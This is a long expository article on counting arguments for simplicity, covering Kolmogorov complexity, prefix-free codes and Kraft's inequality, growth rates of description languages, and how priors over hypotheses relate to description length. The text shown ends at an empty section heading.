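# Counting arguments for simplicity: why short descriptions are rare and what that implies about hidden structure

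## What is being counted when descriptions are counted by length?

In a counting argument for simplicity, the number of descriptions of each length is the basis for preferring hypotheses with short descriptions. A fixed stock of symbols can form only a few short strings but very many long ones, so only a few things can have short descriptions. Mathematicians use this fact to define randomness, and philosophers use it to put numbers on Occam's razor, the advice to choose the simplest explanation that fits. Other writers have applied it to questions about hidden structure, such as whether a longer program, an unseen reality or, in an AI system, a concealed goal lies behind observable behaviour.

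Vitányi, in *Randomness*, traces the counting argument to Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked why a hundred heads in a row seem extraordinary when any other particular run of a hundred tosses is equally improbable. Laplace answered that sequences with an easily grasped rule are few, while irregular ones are incomparably more numerous. He had no definition of "regular", but in the 1960s Andrei Kolmogorov defined a regular object as one with a short description. Gács (2021), in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness*, explains that such objects must be scarce because there are few short strings to serve as descriptions.

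### Strings and the rules for reading them

An alphabet is a finite set of symbols, and a string is a finite sequence of them. A string describes something only under rules of interpretation. A *specification string* is a string that picks out one structure, hypothesis or program under fixed rules, and its *description length* is the number of symbols in it. When the alphabet is binary (0 and 1), length is measured in bits.

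A toy language with three symbols illustrates this. The symbol a writes the letter a, b writes the letter b, and D doubles everything written so far. Read from left to right, abD yields abab, and abDDDD yields ab sixteen times, which is thirty-two letters from six symbols. Different descriptions can have the same result, as aa and aD both yield aa. All the counting below depends on the fact that no description has more than one result.

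The toy language also fails to shorten some orderly sequences. A single a followed by thirty-one b's looks very orderly, but describing it still takes the full thirty-two symbols, because D can only double the whole page and no opening stretch of the sequence consists of the same block written twice. A language with an instruction for "repeat the last letter" would give it a short description.

Now the count. A string of length n over an alphabet of k symbols involves n choices with k options each, so there are k^n such strings. In the binary case the number of strings *shorter* than n is

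1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−1) = 2^n − 1,

where the leading 1 stands for the empty string. All the shorter binary strings together fall one short of the number at length n alone.

| Length n | Binary strings of length n | Binary strings shorter than n | Toy-language strings of length n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,023 | 59,049 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,575 | 3,486,784,401 |
| 100 | about 1.27 × 10^30 | one fewer | about 5.15 × 10^47 |

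A larger alphabet makes the imbalance greater. With k symbols, there are (k^n − 1)/(k − 1) strings shorter than n, so the toy language has only about half as many of these as strings of length n. The table includes every string, even those that have no meaning in a given language. The toy language has no such strings, but in most programming languages nearly all strings are meaningless.

### Why most strings have no short description

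Suppose that someone wants descriptions for strings of n bits, each at least c bits shorter than the string itself. The candidates are the binary strings of length n − c or less, and there are 2^(n−c+1) − 1 of them. Each can describe at most one string. There are 2^n strings waiting for a description, so the fraction that can have one this short is less than

2^(n−c+1) / 2^n = 1/2^(c−1).

By the pigeonhole principle, some strings must lack a short description, because there are more strings than short descriptions and each description specifies only one string. For any length n, fewer than 1 in 2^9, or 1 in 512, of the n-bit strings can be shortened by ten bits or more. With n = 20, for instance, there are 1,048,576 strings but only 2,047 descriptions of ten bits or fewer. Fewer than 1 in 524,288 strings of any given length can be shortened by twenty bits or more.

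Textbooks often give the bound as 1/2^c, which applies to savings of more than c bits rather than at least c. This shifts the result by one bit. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, uses this convention to conclude that more than three quarters of all strings cannot be shortened by more than two bits. He adds that when the descriptions are computer programs, the fraction that can be shortened this much is below the bound, because some short programs never halt, some print strings of a different length, and some print a string that another short program already prints. The proof assumes that every short program halts and prints a different string of the right length.

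The proof holds for any description language. A designer can choose which strings get the short descriptions, but only by taking those descriptions away from other strings, as Shen (2015) observes in *Around Kolmogorov complexity*. Shen asks what is wrong with a software company that advertises a program that compresses every sufficiently long file to at most 90 per cent of its size. The program would have to save at least 100 bits on every 1,000-bit file, but fewer than one in 2^99 of those files can be shortened that much. Real compressors succeed because the files people keep are full of regularities, which makes them a tiny and unrepresentative part of all possible files.

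### Kolmogorov complexity

The trouble with the a followed by thirty-one b's arose because one notation was too limited. To avoid such problems, Ray Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently proposed in the 1960s that descriptions be treated as computer programs. A *universal machine* is a computer that can run any other computer's programs, given a suitable interpreter. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that makes a chosen universal machine output x. Switching to another universal machine changes K(x) by at most a constant that is the same for every x.

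A row of ten thousand 1s has low complexity. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, give a one-line loop that prints it, and the only part of the loop that grows with the length of the row is the number 10,000, which takes 14 bits. Appearances can mislead in harder cases. Vitányi prints these two strings of 26 bits:

01000110110000010100111001

10010011011000111011010000

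The first string lists all binary strings in order (0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11, 000 and so on) with the commas left out. The second came from flipping a quarter. At 26 bits, the difference in their description lengths hardly matters, because the fixed overhead of any real programming language would exceed it. If both strings are continued to a million bits, the difference becomes enormous. The list still needs only a short program and about 20 bits to specify where to stop. For the coin tosses, there is almost certainly no program much shorter than the string itself, which is a million bits long.

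Gács repeats an example from the mathematician Leonid Levin that shows why description length matters. In some country the ruling party wins thirty elections in a row with 99 point something per cent of the vote, and in every second election the digit after the decimal point matches the corresponding digit of π. If the elections are fair, this sequence of thirty digits has probability 10^−30, the same as any other. But a typical sequence takes about 100 bits to describe, whereas here a program for π can generate half of the digits. That saves about 50 bits, less the length of the program. The program's length might cancel much of the saving over thirty elections but not over three hundred, when it would be hard to defend the claim that chance had produced the digits.

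However, no program can compute K(x) for every x. Suppose one could. Another program could then use it to go through all strings in order until it found one with complexity above 1,000,000, and print that string. Say the instructions take 100,000 bits, a figure chosen only for illustration, and the number 1,000,000 takes about 40 more in a format that marks its own end. Then a program of roughly 100,040 bits would print a string that no program of a million bits or fewer can print, which is a contradiction. If the instructions are longer, replacing the million with a large enough number gives the same contradiction. The argument is a strict version of Berry's paradox, about "the smallest number that cannot be described by twenty syllables or less", a phrase that describes the number in nineteen.

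Upper bounds on K(x) are easier to find. The length of any program that prints x is one, and so is the length of a compressed file of x plus the length of the decompressor. Running all programs for longer and longer will eventually find the shortest one that prints x, but in general we can't know when that has happened, because a shorter program that is still running may yet print x.

Lower bounds on complexity are much harder to prove. Chaitin proved that any sound formal system of mathematics can prove "K(x) is greater than m" only for m below some fixed ceiling, which Shen roughly estimates at no more than 100,000 bits for most natural choices. A string of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity above that ceiling, but standard set theory cannot prove this of that string. Counting shows that nearly all long strings are complex, but for almost any given string, it does not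 settle whether that string is one of them.

### Codes that mark their own end

So far each description has had a visible end, but a machine that reads a stream of 0s and 1s can't see where a program stops. If a blank space marks the end, then, as Bédard remarks, the alphabet has three symbols and the bit count is slightly too low. The missing end mark causes a more serious problem when we assign probabilities. If every binary string of length n gets the weight 2^−n, the 2^n strings of each length have a total weight of 1, and since there is no maximum length, the sum over all lengths is infinite. Solomonoff's first attempt to assign probabilities to the outputs of random programs failed for this reason.

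The remedy is a *prefix-free code*, a set of strings none of which is the beginning of another. Bédard's example uses the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111. A reader who receives 0111010110 can split it unambiguously into 0, 111, 0, 10 and 110, because each codeword is complete when its last bit arrives. Levin, Gács and Chaitin applied the same requirement to programs in 1974 and 1975, according to *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010). From here on, K(x) means the length of the shortest program for x in a prefix-free set. The bound on compressible strings still applies, because prefix-free programs are a subset of the binary strings already counted.

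Self-marking makes a description only slightly longer if the length is encoded efficiently. The crude method marks the length of an n-bit string by putting n 1s and a 0 in front of it, which turns 1,000 bits into 2,001. Grünwald and Vitányi describe a better method, which writes the length in binary and applies the crude method only to that number. The same string then takes about 1,020 bits.

How many short codewords can a prefix-free code have? Kraft, in *A device for quantizing, grouping, and coding amplitude-modulated pulses*, his 1949 master's thesis at MIT, published the exact limit. If the codewords have lengths l1, l2, l3 and so on, then

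2^(−l1) + 2^(−l2) + 2^(−l3) + … ≤ 1.

The proof uses the line from 0 to 1, with its numbers written in binary, such as 0.0110…, and assigns each codeword the interval of numbers whose digits after the point begin with that codeword. The codeword 0 gets the interval from 0 to ½, since those numbers begin 0.0. The codeword 10 gets ½ to ¾, 110 gets ¾ to ⅞, and 111 gets the rest. In general, a codeword of length l gets an interval of length 2^(−l), because each extra digit halves the range. Two intervals can overlap only if some number's digits after the point begin with both codewords. The shorter codeword would then be the beginning of the longer one, which a prefix-free code forbids. So the intervals don't overlap, and since they all lie within a line of length 1, their lengths add up to at most 1.

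Conversely, any list of codeword lengths that satisfies the inequality can be turned into a prefix-free code. If we order the lengths from shortest to longest and lay their stretches end to end from 0, each stretch starts at a multiple of its own width, so it corresponds exactly to one binary codeword, and these codewords form the code. The same reasoning works for an alphabet of k symbols, with k in place of 2.

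Adding a fourth symbol for "stop" makes the toy language prefix-free. At two bits a symbol, a program with m instructions takes 2(m + 1) bits, and there are 3^m such programs. Together they take up ¼ of the line for m = 0, 3/16 for m = 1, 9/64 for m = 2 and so on. These shares add up to exactly 1, so the infinite set of programs fits on the line with no length left over.

By Kraft's inequality, the shares of the unit interval that codewords occupy add up to at most 1, and shorter codewords occupy larger shares. A one-bit codeword takes up half of the interval, and a ten-bit codeword about a thousandth. No more than 2^m objects can therefore have a complexity of m bits or less, since each occupies at least 2^(−m) of the interval. The shares can also be read as probabilities. If a machine takes its program from tosses of a fair coin, the first l tosses spell out a given program of length l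 with probability 2^(−l), which is the weight that the universal prior assigns to that program.

### Prior and posterior

A *prior* is the probability given to a hypothesis before the evidence in question is considered. The *posterior* is its probability afterwards. Bayes' rule connects them:

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E),

where H is the hypothesis, E the evidence, and P(E) the overall probability of the evidence, averaged over all the hypotheses in play according to their priors.

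Take a box with 1,000 fair coins and one that has heads on both sides. Someone draws a coin blindly and tosses ten heads in a row. The prior for the two-headed coin is 1/1,001, about 0.1 per cent. It gives ten heads with probability 1, while a fair coin does so with probability 1/1,024. The posterior is therefore

1 / (1 + 1,000/1,024) ≈ 0.506.

Ten tosses have raised the probability of an unlikely hypothesis to slightly more than one half. This result depends on how probable each hypothesis was at the start and how strongly it predicted the tosses. Suppose the box had held two two-headed coins, one of solid copper and one of plated lead. No run of heads could change the odds between them, because both predict every toss equally well. When hypotheses predict all the evidence equally well, their relative probability depends only on their priors.

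Bayes' rule takes the prior as given, so the prior has to come from somewhere else. One candidate in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) is the indifference principle, which spreads probability evenly over the possibilities. Applied to strings, this principle has the awkward result of favoring long ones. If all binary strings of up to 100 bits are equally likely to be drawn, more than half of them have the full 100 bits, and the chance of drawing one with 90 bits or fewer is about 1 in 1,024. If hypotheses are specification strings and the true one is drawn this way, it is probably long.

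In his essay, Vitányi agrees with Laplace that regular sequences are rare because there are so few short descriptions, and a page later he adopts the principle that objects with short descriptions are more likely a priori than objects with only long ones. In a blind draw, a particular string of 5 bits comes up exactly as often as a particular string of 100 bits, and long strings come up more often overall only because there are more of them. These equal chances do not contradict his principle outright, but they give no reason to prefer a short string. A further premise is needed to explain why the scarcity of short descriptions, which makes them improbable in a blind draw, should also be a reason to expect that the truth has one.

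## When does the number of valid descriptions grow more slowly than exponentially?

Only valid strings specify hypotheses, so an argument that relies on short hypotheses being rare works only if the number of valid strings, not just the number of possible strings, grows quickly with length. It usually does, but some notations have hardly more long valid strings than short ones.

The *growth rate* of a set of strings measures how fast they multiply. If N(n) is the number of strings of length n in the set, the growth rate is the limit superior, as n increases, of

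(1/n) × log2 N(n).

A set with growth rate r has roughly 2^(rn) members of length n, so specifying one takes about r bits per symbol. The set of all binary strings has rate 1, and the three-symbol toy language has rate log2 3, about 1.585. No set of strings over k symbols can have a rate above log2 k, because there are only k^n strings of length n.

The limit superior is the highest value that a sequence keeps returning to or approaching, however far along one looks. The definition uses it because an ordinary limit may not exist, as Parker, Yancey and Yancey (2016) point out in *Regular Language Distance and Entropy*. For example, the set of even-length binary strings has 2^n members of length n when n is even and none when n is odd, so the formula gives 1 at every even length and no finite value at odd lengths. Claude Shannon, who introduced the formula to measure the capacity of a communication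 channel, expected the ordinary limit to exist in most cases of interest.

An infinite set of descriptions with growth rate zero is called *sub-exponential*. For every c greater than 1, the number of descriptions of length n in the set is eventually less than c^n.

### Restrictions that leave the growth exponential

Suppose that a binary string is valid only if it has no two adjacent 1s. A valid string of length n ends either in 0, after any valid string of length n − 1, or in 01, after any valid string of length n − 2. Each count is therefore the sum of the previous two, and the counts for lengths 1 to 10 are 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21, 34, 55, 89 and 144. At length 10, 144 of the 1,024 binary strings are valid. At length 100, fewer than one in a billion are valid, but there are still about 9.3 × 10^20 of them. Each extra symbol multiplies the count by about 1.618, so the growth rate, which is the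 base-2 logarithm of that factor, is 0.694.

Forbidding any block of symbols lowers the growth rate of the full set of strings, according to a theorem reported by Ceccherini-Silberstein, Coornaert and colleagues (2012) in *Groups, Graphs, Languages, Automata, Games and Second-order Monadic Logic*. The drop is often slight. For example, forbidding ten 1s in a row reduces the rate from 1 to about 0.9993.

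Other restrictions leave the growth rate unchanged. If 0 is an opening bracket and 1 a closing bracket, only 42 strings of length 10 have properly matched brackets. At length 100 there are about 2 × 10^27, and the growth rate is 1, the same as for all binary strings. Matched strings still make up a shrinking share of all strings as length increases, as do strings without adjacent 1s. *The structure of polynomial growth for tree automata/transducers and MSO set queries* (2025) states that if a set's count grows only as a power of n, its share shrinks to zero, but that the converse is false.

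The count therefore holds even if valid programs are rare. A programming language that allows quoted text has at least 2^n valid programs, one to print each string of n bits, whatever else its grammar forbids.

### What makes the growth sub-exponential

Banning the pair 10 restricts strings far more than banning 11. Once a 1 appears, only 1s can follow, so every valid string is a row of 0s followed by a row of 1s, either of which may be empty. A string of length n can switch from 0s to 1s in n + 1 possible places, so there are 11 valid strings of length 10 and 101 of length 100.

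Growth is sub-exponential whenever the writer has a fixed number of such choices, however long the string is. For example, there are 120 binary strings of length 10 with exactly three 1s, and 161,700 of length 100, which is close to n³/6. If the number of choices rises in proportion to length, growth is exponential again, even if there are few choices per symbol. A template that fixes 99 of every 100 symbols and leaves one bit free has a growth rate of only 0.01, but it still allows 2^100 strings of 10,000 symbols.

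Growth can also be slow because order does not matter. If order matters, there are 2^9 = 512 ways to write 10 as a sum of positive whole numbers, because each way corresponds to a row of ten strokes with cuts in some of the nine gaps. These are called *compositions*. If sums that differ only in order, such as 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 and 4 + 3 + 2 + 1, count as the same, only 42 *partitions* remain. For 100 there are 2^99 compositions, about 6.3 × 10^29, but only 190,569,292 partitions. G. H. Hardy and Srinivasa Ramanujan found in 1918 that the number of partitions of n grows roughly as an exponential of √n. Specifying a partition therefore takes about 3.7√n bits, so the number of bits per symbol shrinks as n grows.

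*Applications of L systems to group theory* (Ciobanu, Elder and Ferov, 2017) discusses a set of strings, due to Grigorchuk and Machì, that has exactly one string of length n for each partition of n. Each string is a sequence of blocks, where a block is an a followed by zero or more b's and no block is shorter than the one before it. For example, aababb has blocks of one, two and three letters, so it stands for 1 + 2 + 3. Without the rule about block lengths, any string that begins with a would be valid, and there would be 2^(n−1) strings of length n.

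Ignoring order does not always slow growth this much. A theory might consist of two axioms of n/2 bits each, in no particular order. There are 2^n ordered pairs, and ignoring order removes only about half of them. Partitions are few because there is only one kind of part of each size, whereas there are exponentially many axioms of each length.

A third source of slow growth is repetition of a fixed pattern. If the valid strings are 01, 0101, 010101 and so on, there is one at each even length. If they consist of any number of copies of 01 followed by any number of copies of 110, the count at length n is still at most proportional to n, because only the numbers of copies can vary. Growth is slow in both cases because the patterns are fixed in advance. If the writer can instead choose any block of n/2 bits and write it twice, there are 2^(n/2) strings at each even length n, so the count grows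 exponentially with a rate of one half.

| Valid binary strings | Number at n = 10 | Number at n = 100 | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,024 | 1.27 × 10^30 | 1 |
| Matched brackets | 42 | 1.98 × 10^27 | 1 |
| No two adjacent 1s | 144 | 9.27 × 10^20 | 0.694 |
| Blocks in order of size (partitions) | 42 | 190,569,292 | 0 |
| Exactly three 1s | 120 | 161,700 | 0 |
| 0s followed by 1s | 11 | 101 | 0 |
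| Copies of 01 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A count at a single length is weak evidence of how fast the number of descriptions grows. There are as many matched bracket strings as partitions at length 10, but at length 100 the bracket strings outnumber the partitions by about 10^19 to one.

### Polynomial or exponential

For the rules that define regular and context-free languages, the number of valid descriptions grows either exponentially or no faster than some power of n. A *regular language* is a set of strings that can be recognised by a finite automaton, a machine that reads a string symbol by symbol and whose only memory is a fixed number of internal states. A *context-free language* is a set that a similar machine can recognise if it also has a stack, an unlimited store in which only the top item is accessible. The stack lets the machine check that brackets match, which a finite automaton cannot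 do. Much of the syntax of programming languages is context-free.

In *Finding the growth rate of a regular language in polynomial time*, Krieger, Rampersad and Shallit (2007) call a language *sparse* if some polynomial in n bounds the number of its strings of length n, for every n. Every context-free language, and so every regular one, either is sparse or grows exponentially. They remark that researchers have discovered this result independently at least six times.

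The proof for regular languages shows where exponential growth comes from. Suppose an automaton is in some state, and reading either of two words, x or y, brings it back to that state. Suppose also that xy and yx are different strings. They have the same length, so joining m blocks, each either xy or yx, gives 2^m different strings of equal length. The automaton accepts all of them once the same beginning and ending are added. For strings without adjacent 1s, x can be 0 and y can be 10. Each block is then either 010 or 100, which gives 2^m valid strings of length 3m.

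If no state has two such words, then all the words that lead from a state back to itself are repetitions of a single word. Every string in the language then follows one of finitely many schemes, in which fixed words repeat between fixed pieces and only the numbers of repetitions vary. With k repeated words, the count grows no faster than n^(k−1). The row of 0s followed by 1s has two repeated words, so its count grows in proportion to n. Krieger and colleagues turn this proof into an efficient procedure for determining which kind of growth any finite automaton's language has.

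The number of partition strings grows faster than any polynomial but slower than any exponential, so they are sub-exponential but not sparse. This *intermediate* growth means they belong to neither class of language. Ciobanu and colleagues generate them with a rewriting system of a type the biologist Aristid Lindenmayer devised to model growing organisms. The system applies a rule to the whole string at once. One rule opens a new block at the front and another lengthens every block by one letter, so the blocks stay in order of size.

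Partition numbers are also a threshold for growth in other counting problems. *Overview of some general results in combinatorial enumeration* (2008) reports a theorem about families of networks in which deleting a node from any member leaves another member. If networks that differ only in their node labels count as one, the number of networks with n nodes in such a family either grows at most polynomially or is eventually at least the number of partitions of n.

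### Re-indexing

Descriptions in a sub-exponential set use more symbols than necessary. A hundred bits can distinguish 2^100 things, but only 101 strings of that length have all their 0s before their 1s, and seven bits are enough to distinguish those. A new notation can remove the extra symbols if the set is *enumerable*, meaning that some program can list its members.

Shen uses the method to prove that if a program can list a family of sets, the nth of which has at most 2^n members, then every member of the nth set has a description of n + c bits, where c is a constant. In the present case, whenever the listing program produces a string of length n, that string receives the next unused number for that length. Its new description consists of n and this number. A decoder reads both, runs the listing program again, and stops when it reaches the right string. The description takes

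log2 N(n) + O(log n) bits,

where O(log n) stands for an amount at most proportional to log n. It covers the cost of writing n and of marking where each part ends.

A row of 0s and 1s of length 100 can be described in 21 bits plus a fixed program for listing and decoding. Writing 100 in a form that marks its own end takes 14 bits, and identifying the row among the 101 valid rows of that length takes 7. For a row of length one million, the total is only 51 bits plus the fixed program. By the same method, a partition of 100 takes 42 bits. A string of length 100 without adjacent 1s still takes 84, because each symbol carries about 0.7 bits of information.

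For most members of a set, no other notation can do much better. A bound in *New Applications of the Incompressibility Method* implies that at least 31 in 32 of the partitions of 100 need descriptions of 22 bits or more, whatever fixed background information the decoder has.

Re-indexing also makes the growth roughly exponential. We can number the members of any infinite enumerable set 1, 2, 3 and so on in the order the program lists them. Apart from end marks and the fixed program, the description of member i then takes about log2 i bits, so the number of members with descriptions of at most m bits grows roughly as 2^m. This is true even of the strings that repeat 01, whose number grew slowly only because the old notation has at most one of them at each length. A million copies of 01 take two million symbols in that notation, but the number 1,000,000 takes only 20 bits.

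This reasoning fails if the set is not enumerable. Suppose someone chooses one binary string of each length by tossing a coin for each bit. The set has one member at every length, so its growth rate is zero. But almost certainly no program can list it, and nearly all of its members need descriptions about as long as themselves, so their symbols are not wasted despite the set's slow growth.

### The number of minimal programs

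Conversely, the exponential growth might come mainly from padding. Many long programs are short programs with unnecessary additions, such as instructions that never run, and the count might grow slowly once these were removed.

A short proof in the online discussion *Does the Solomonoff Prior Double-Count Simplicity?* shows that the number of minimal programs still grows exponentially with length. The minimal program for a string S is the shortest one that prints S and halts. Different strings have different minimal programs, because each program prints only one string. If S has at most n bits, its minimal program has at most n + c bits, because a fixed instruction of c bits followed by S also prints S. So at least 2^(n+1) − 1 minimal programs have n + c bits or fewer, one for each string of at most n bits.

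Suppose the fixed instruction takes 1,000 bits. Then at least 2^1001 − 1 minimal programs have 2,000 bits or fewer. That is about one in 2^1000 of all binary strings up to that length, but this guaranteed share stays about the same at greater lengths, so the guaranteed minimum number of programs roughly doubles with each extra bit. The proof counts programs *up to* a given length because a programming language might, for example, allow only programs with an even number of bits.

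If programs have to mark their own end, the program that contains S must also encode the length of S. The number of extra bits grows only as log n, so they reduce the guaranteed count by at most a power of n, as a factor, and the growth rate is still 1. Removing every duplicate and all the padding therefore leaves exponentially many programs, each with a different output.

### Why the alphabet must be finite

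All these counts assume a finite alphabet. If there were a separate symbol for every whole number, infinitely many strings would have length one. Every hypothesis on an infinite list could then have a one-symbol name, so the pigeonhole argument would fail. The strings of length one also could not have equal positive probabilities, because their sum would be infinite. Formulas that count an arbitrary real constant as a single symbol have the same problem.

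If we spell out the symbols in a finite alphabet, symbol number j takes about log2 j bits, and only finitely many hypotheses again have descriptions below any given length. With a very large finite alphabet, the number of descriptions still grows exponentially with length, but length can become almost useless for comparing hypotheses. With 2^1000 symbols, for example, every hypothesis that has a 1,000-bit description could have a one-symbol description.

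### Probabilities for a slowly growing set

The growth rate matters for priors because the probabilities of rival hypotheses cannot add up to more than 1. Suppose the strings of length n together receive probability 1/(n(n + 1)). These probabilities (1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on) add up to 1. If every binary string is valid and strings of the same length share their probability equally, each string of length 100 receives about 8 × 10^−35. Each further symbol cuts that share by slightly more than half.

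If the only valid strings are rows of 0s followed by 1s, each string of length 100 has probability 1/1,020,100, or about one in a million. At length 200, the probability is about one in eight million. Doubling the length divides the probability by about eight, whereas it would divide it by more than 2^100 if all binary strings were valid. Longer strings in the restricted set are still less probable, but their probability falls as a power of the length rather than exponentially.

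In the re-indexed notation, the same probabilities fall roughly exponentially with description length. One in 1,020,100 is close to 2^−20, and the re-indexed description of a row of length 100 has 21 bits plus the fixed program. The same prior can therefore impose an exponential penalty per bit in the compact notation and a mild penalty per symbol in the wasteful one. When the number of valid descriptions grows more slowly than exponentially with length, the rule that probabilities add up to 1 does not force each hypothesis's probability to fall exponentially with its description length. Anyone who claims such a penalty on the basis of this rule must show that the number of valid descriptions grows exponentially in the notation used to measure their length.

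## Why should the scarcity of short hypotheses count in their favour?

In a blind draw, a particular short string is no more likely to come up than a particular long one, so scarcity alone does not favour simplicity. Two arguments can supply the missing step. The first is that the probabilities of rival hypotheses cannot add up to more than 1, so the numerous long hypotheses must share a limited total. The second is that a rule from a small set is unlikely to fit a large body of data by luck, and this argument does not use prior probabilities.

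### Sharing a total of 1

Suppose that every binary string specifies a hypothesis and that no two hypotheses can both be true. The 2^n hypotheses of length n have a total probability of at most 1, so their average probability is at most 2^−n. This limit is slightly less than one in a million for 20 bits and about 8 × 10^−31 for 100 bits. The limit is looser if the number of valid descriptions grows more slowly than exponentially with length, because fewer hypotheses then share the total.

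In *When Is Parsimony a Virtue?*, Huemer (2009) credits a version of this argument to the geophysicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys. For any phenomenon there is a simplest theory but no most complex one, because one can always add a complication. Probabilities spread over endlessly many levels of complexity must eventually shrink towards zero.

An individual long hypothesis can be probable. For example, a prior can give 90 per cent to one hypothesis of 1,000 bits and divide the remaining 10 per cent among all the others. The average for 1,000-bit hypotheses is still below 2^−1000, because 2^1000 of them share a total probability of less than 1. Huemer similarly notes that the probabilities of levels of complexity may rise to a peak before they fall, though he adds that a peak looks arbitrary unless something is special about that level.

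The probabilities must sum to 1, which limits the number of exceptions. Across all lengths, at most 100 hypotheses can have a probability of 1 per cent or more. At most 1,024 of the 1,048,576 hypotheses of 20 bits can have a probability of 1/1,024 or more. For any threshold above zero, there is a cutoff length beyond which no hypothesis reaches it. But the cutoff depends on the prior. If the prior puts a million-bit hypothesis above the threshold, the cutoff is at least a million bits.

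The requirement that probabilities sum to 1 does not guarantee short hypotheses any minimum probability. The online essay *A proof of Occam's razor* equates the claim that simpler hypotheses should on average have higher priors with the claim that probability goes to zero as complexity goes to infinity. Only the second claim follows from the requirement. A prior can give 10-bit hypotheses so little probability that their average is below that of 1,000-bit hypotheses. But if a particular 10-bit hypothesis has a probability of, say, one in a million, fewer than a million others can equal it, so nearly all long hypotheses must be less probable.

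### One complex hypothesis and "some complex hypothesis"

The size of a short hypothesis's advantage depends on the prior. The table compares a single 10-bit hypothesis with a single 20-bit one under three priors, each of which sums to 1.

| Prior | A given 10-bit hypothesis | A given 20-bit hypothesis | Odds | Chance that the truth has more than 10 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all strings of 1 to 100 bits | 3.9 × 10^−31 | 3.9 × 10^−31 | 1 to 1 | almost 1 |
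| 1/(n(n + 1)) for each length n, shared equally | 8.9 × 10^−6 | 2.3 × 10^−9 | about 3,900 to 1 | 1/11 |
| 2^−n for each length n, shared equally | 9.5 × 10^−7 | 9.1 × 10^−13 | about 1,000,000 to 1 | 1/1,024 |

There are 1,024 times as many 20-bit strings as 10-bit ones. A uniform prior gives the 20-bit strings 1,024 times as much total probability, so every string is equally probable. If each length n is instead weighted by 1/(n(n + 1)), the 10-bit strings together get 3.8 times as much probability as the 20-bit strings, and each 10-bit string is favoured by a further factor of 1,024 because its total is divided among fewer strings. With weights of 2^−n, both factors are 1,024. The universal prior assigns 2^−n to each program rather than to each length, so it favours a 10-bit program over a 20-bit one by 1,024 to 1.

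A given short hypothesis can be more probable than a given long one even if the truth is probably long. If the truth is 100 times as likely to have 20 bits as to have 10, and hypotheses of the same length are equally probable, then each 10-bit hypothesis is still about ten times as probable as each 20-bit one. This advantage disappears only if the total probability of each length grows as fast as the number of hypotheses of that length. Such growth cannot continue forever, because the totals add up to at most 1, so the uniform prior needs a cutoff.

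Suppose a detective in a village of 100 people is 90 per cent sure that two of them committed a crime together and 10 per cent sure that one person acted alone. Dividing the 90 per cent equally among the 4,950 possible pairs gives each pair a probability of about 0.018 per cent. Dividing the 10 per cent equally among the 100 lone suspects gives each of them 0.1 per cent, more than five times as much. The detective should bet that there were two culprits, even though any particular pair is a worse bet than any particular lone suspect.

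Huemer calls this the numerousness account and points out that accepting it doesn't require believing that nature is simple. He also suggests that complex theories are more numerous because each new entity in a theory usually allows several accounts of what that entity is like.

But dividing probability equally within each length is itself a choice. The uniform prior treats all strings alike and so does not favour short ones, whereas a prior that gives each length roughly equal weight strongly favours them. Counting does not determine whether strings or lengths should be treated equally. Kelly (2005), in *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation*, judges the textbook defences of Ockham's razor to be wishful, circular or irrelevant, and the charge of circularity is fair against anyone who chooses a prior because it favours short hypotheses. He instead looks for the method that needs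 the fewest changes of conclusion before reaching the truth.

### Would any other order do as well?

The claim that probabilities approach zero has little to do with length. If we list the hypotheses in any order, their probabilities must approach zero along the list, because infinitely many of them add up to at most 1. Suppose we score theories written in English by their number of letters, but count every *e* as ten. Only finitely many texts have any given score, so probabilities must also approach zero as the score rises. By this reasoning, scientists should prefer theories with fewer *e*s as well as shorter ones. The limit on averages doesn't single out length either, because the number of texts with a given score also grows exponentially.

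One reply is that every list of hypotheses eventually runs out of short ones. Fewer than 2^n binary hypotheses are shorter than n bits, so after the last of these, every hypothesis on the list has at least n bits. This is correct, but it supports only a claim about the limit. Scientists compare a handful of theories at a time, and any finite selection can appear in any order at the start of some list. A prior can also give the highest probability to the longest of them without violating any rule of probability.

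A better reply uses re-indexing, which describes a hypothesis by its position on a list together with the program that generates the list. Hypotheses early on such a list are therefore always simple by this measure. The reply is weak when the program is long. If the program takes 10,000 bits, a place near the top of the list shows only that a hypothesis has a description slightly longer than 10,000 bits, which doesn't help choose between theories whose lengths differ by 50 bits.

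One can also reject the ordinary rules of probability. A contributor to the online discussion *Is simplicity truth indicative* suggests giving every hypothesis on an infinite list the same infinitesimal probability, greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number, so that the probabilities never decline. But only finitely many hypotheses are shorter than a billion bits, so their total probability is also infinitesimal. Anyone who adopts this prior must be practically certain, for any length they name, that the truth is longer.

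### Hypotheses that overlap or form a continuum

The hypotheses' probabilities are limited to a sum of 1 only if the hypotheses exclude one another. In an endless series of fair coin tosses, there are infinitely many statements of the form "toss n lands heads", and they get longer as n grows, but each has probability one half. A longer statement can even be more probable than a shorter one. For example, "Smith or Jones did it" is at least as probable as "Smith did it".

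A standard remedy is to count only complete hypotheses, which specify everything that will be observed. Scientific theories seldom do. Huemer, who defines a model as a theory with some numbers left open, compares the linear model y = A + Bx with the parabolic model y = A + Bx + Cx². If C could be zero, every line would also count as a parabola, and the parabolic model would be at least as probable as the linear one. Huemer therefore stipulates that C is not zero.

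Even then, the sum applies more directly to particular curves and does not show that the parabolic model is less probable. Suppose that each model has probability one half and that each open number has a thousand equally likely values. A particular line then has a probability of one in two million, and a particular parabola one in two billion, because a parabola has one more open number.

The thousand values stand in for a continuum. If A can be any real number in some range, with probability spread smoothly over it, each exact value, simple or complicated, has probability zero. Huemer solves this by reading a specific theory as the claim that its values are approximately correct. Another solution is to consider only theories with finite descriptions, which can be put in a single list. But most real numbers have no finite description, so the true value of a physical constant might be missing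 from the list, and approximations to it may overlap.

Observation can't distinguish between programs that produce the same output. *General Mathematical Proof of Occam's Razor* (2025) reports that when every model's prediction is weighted equally, the result matches the prediction of the simplest models, even though most of the models are complex.

### Fitting the data by luck

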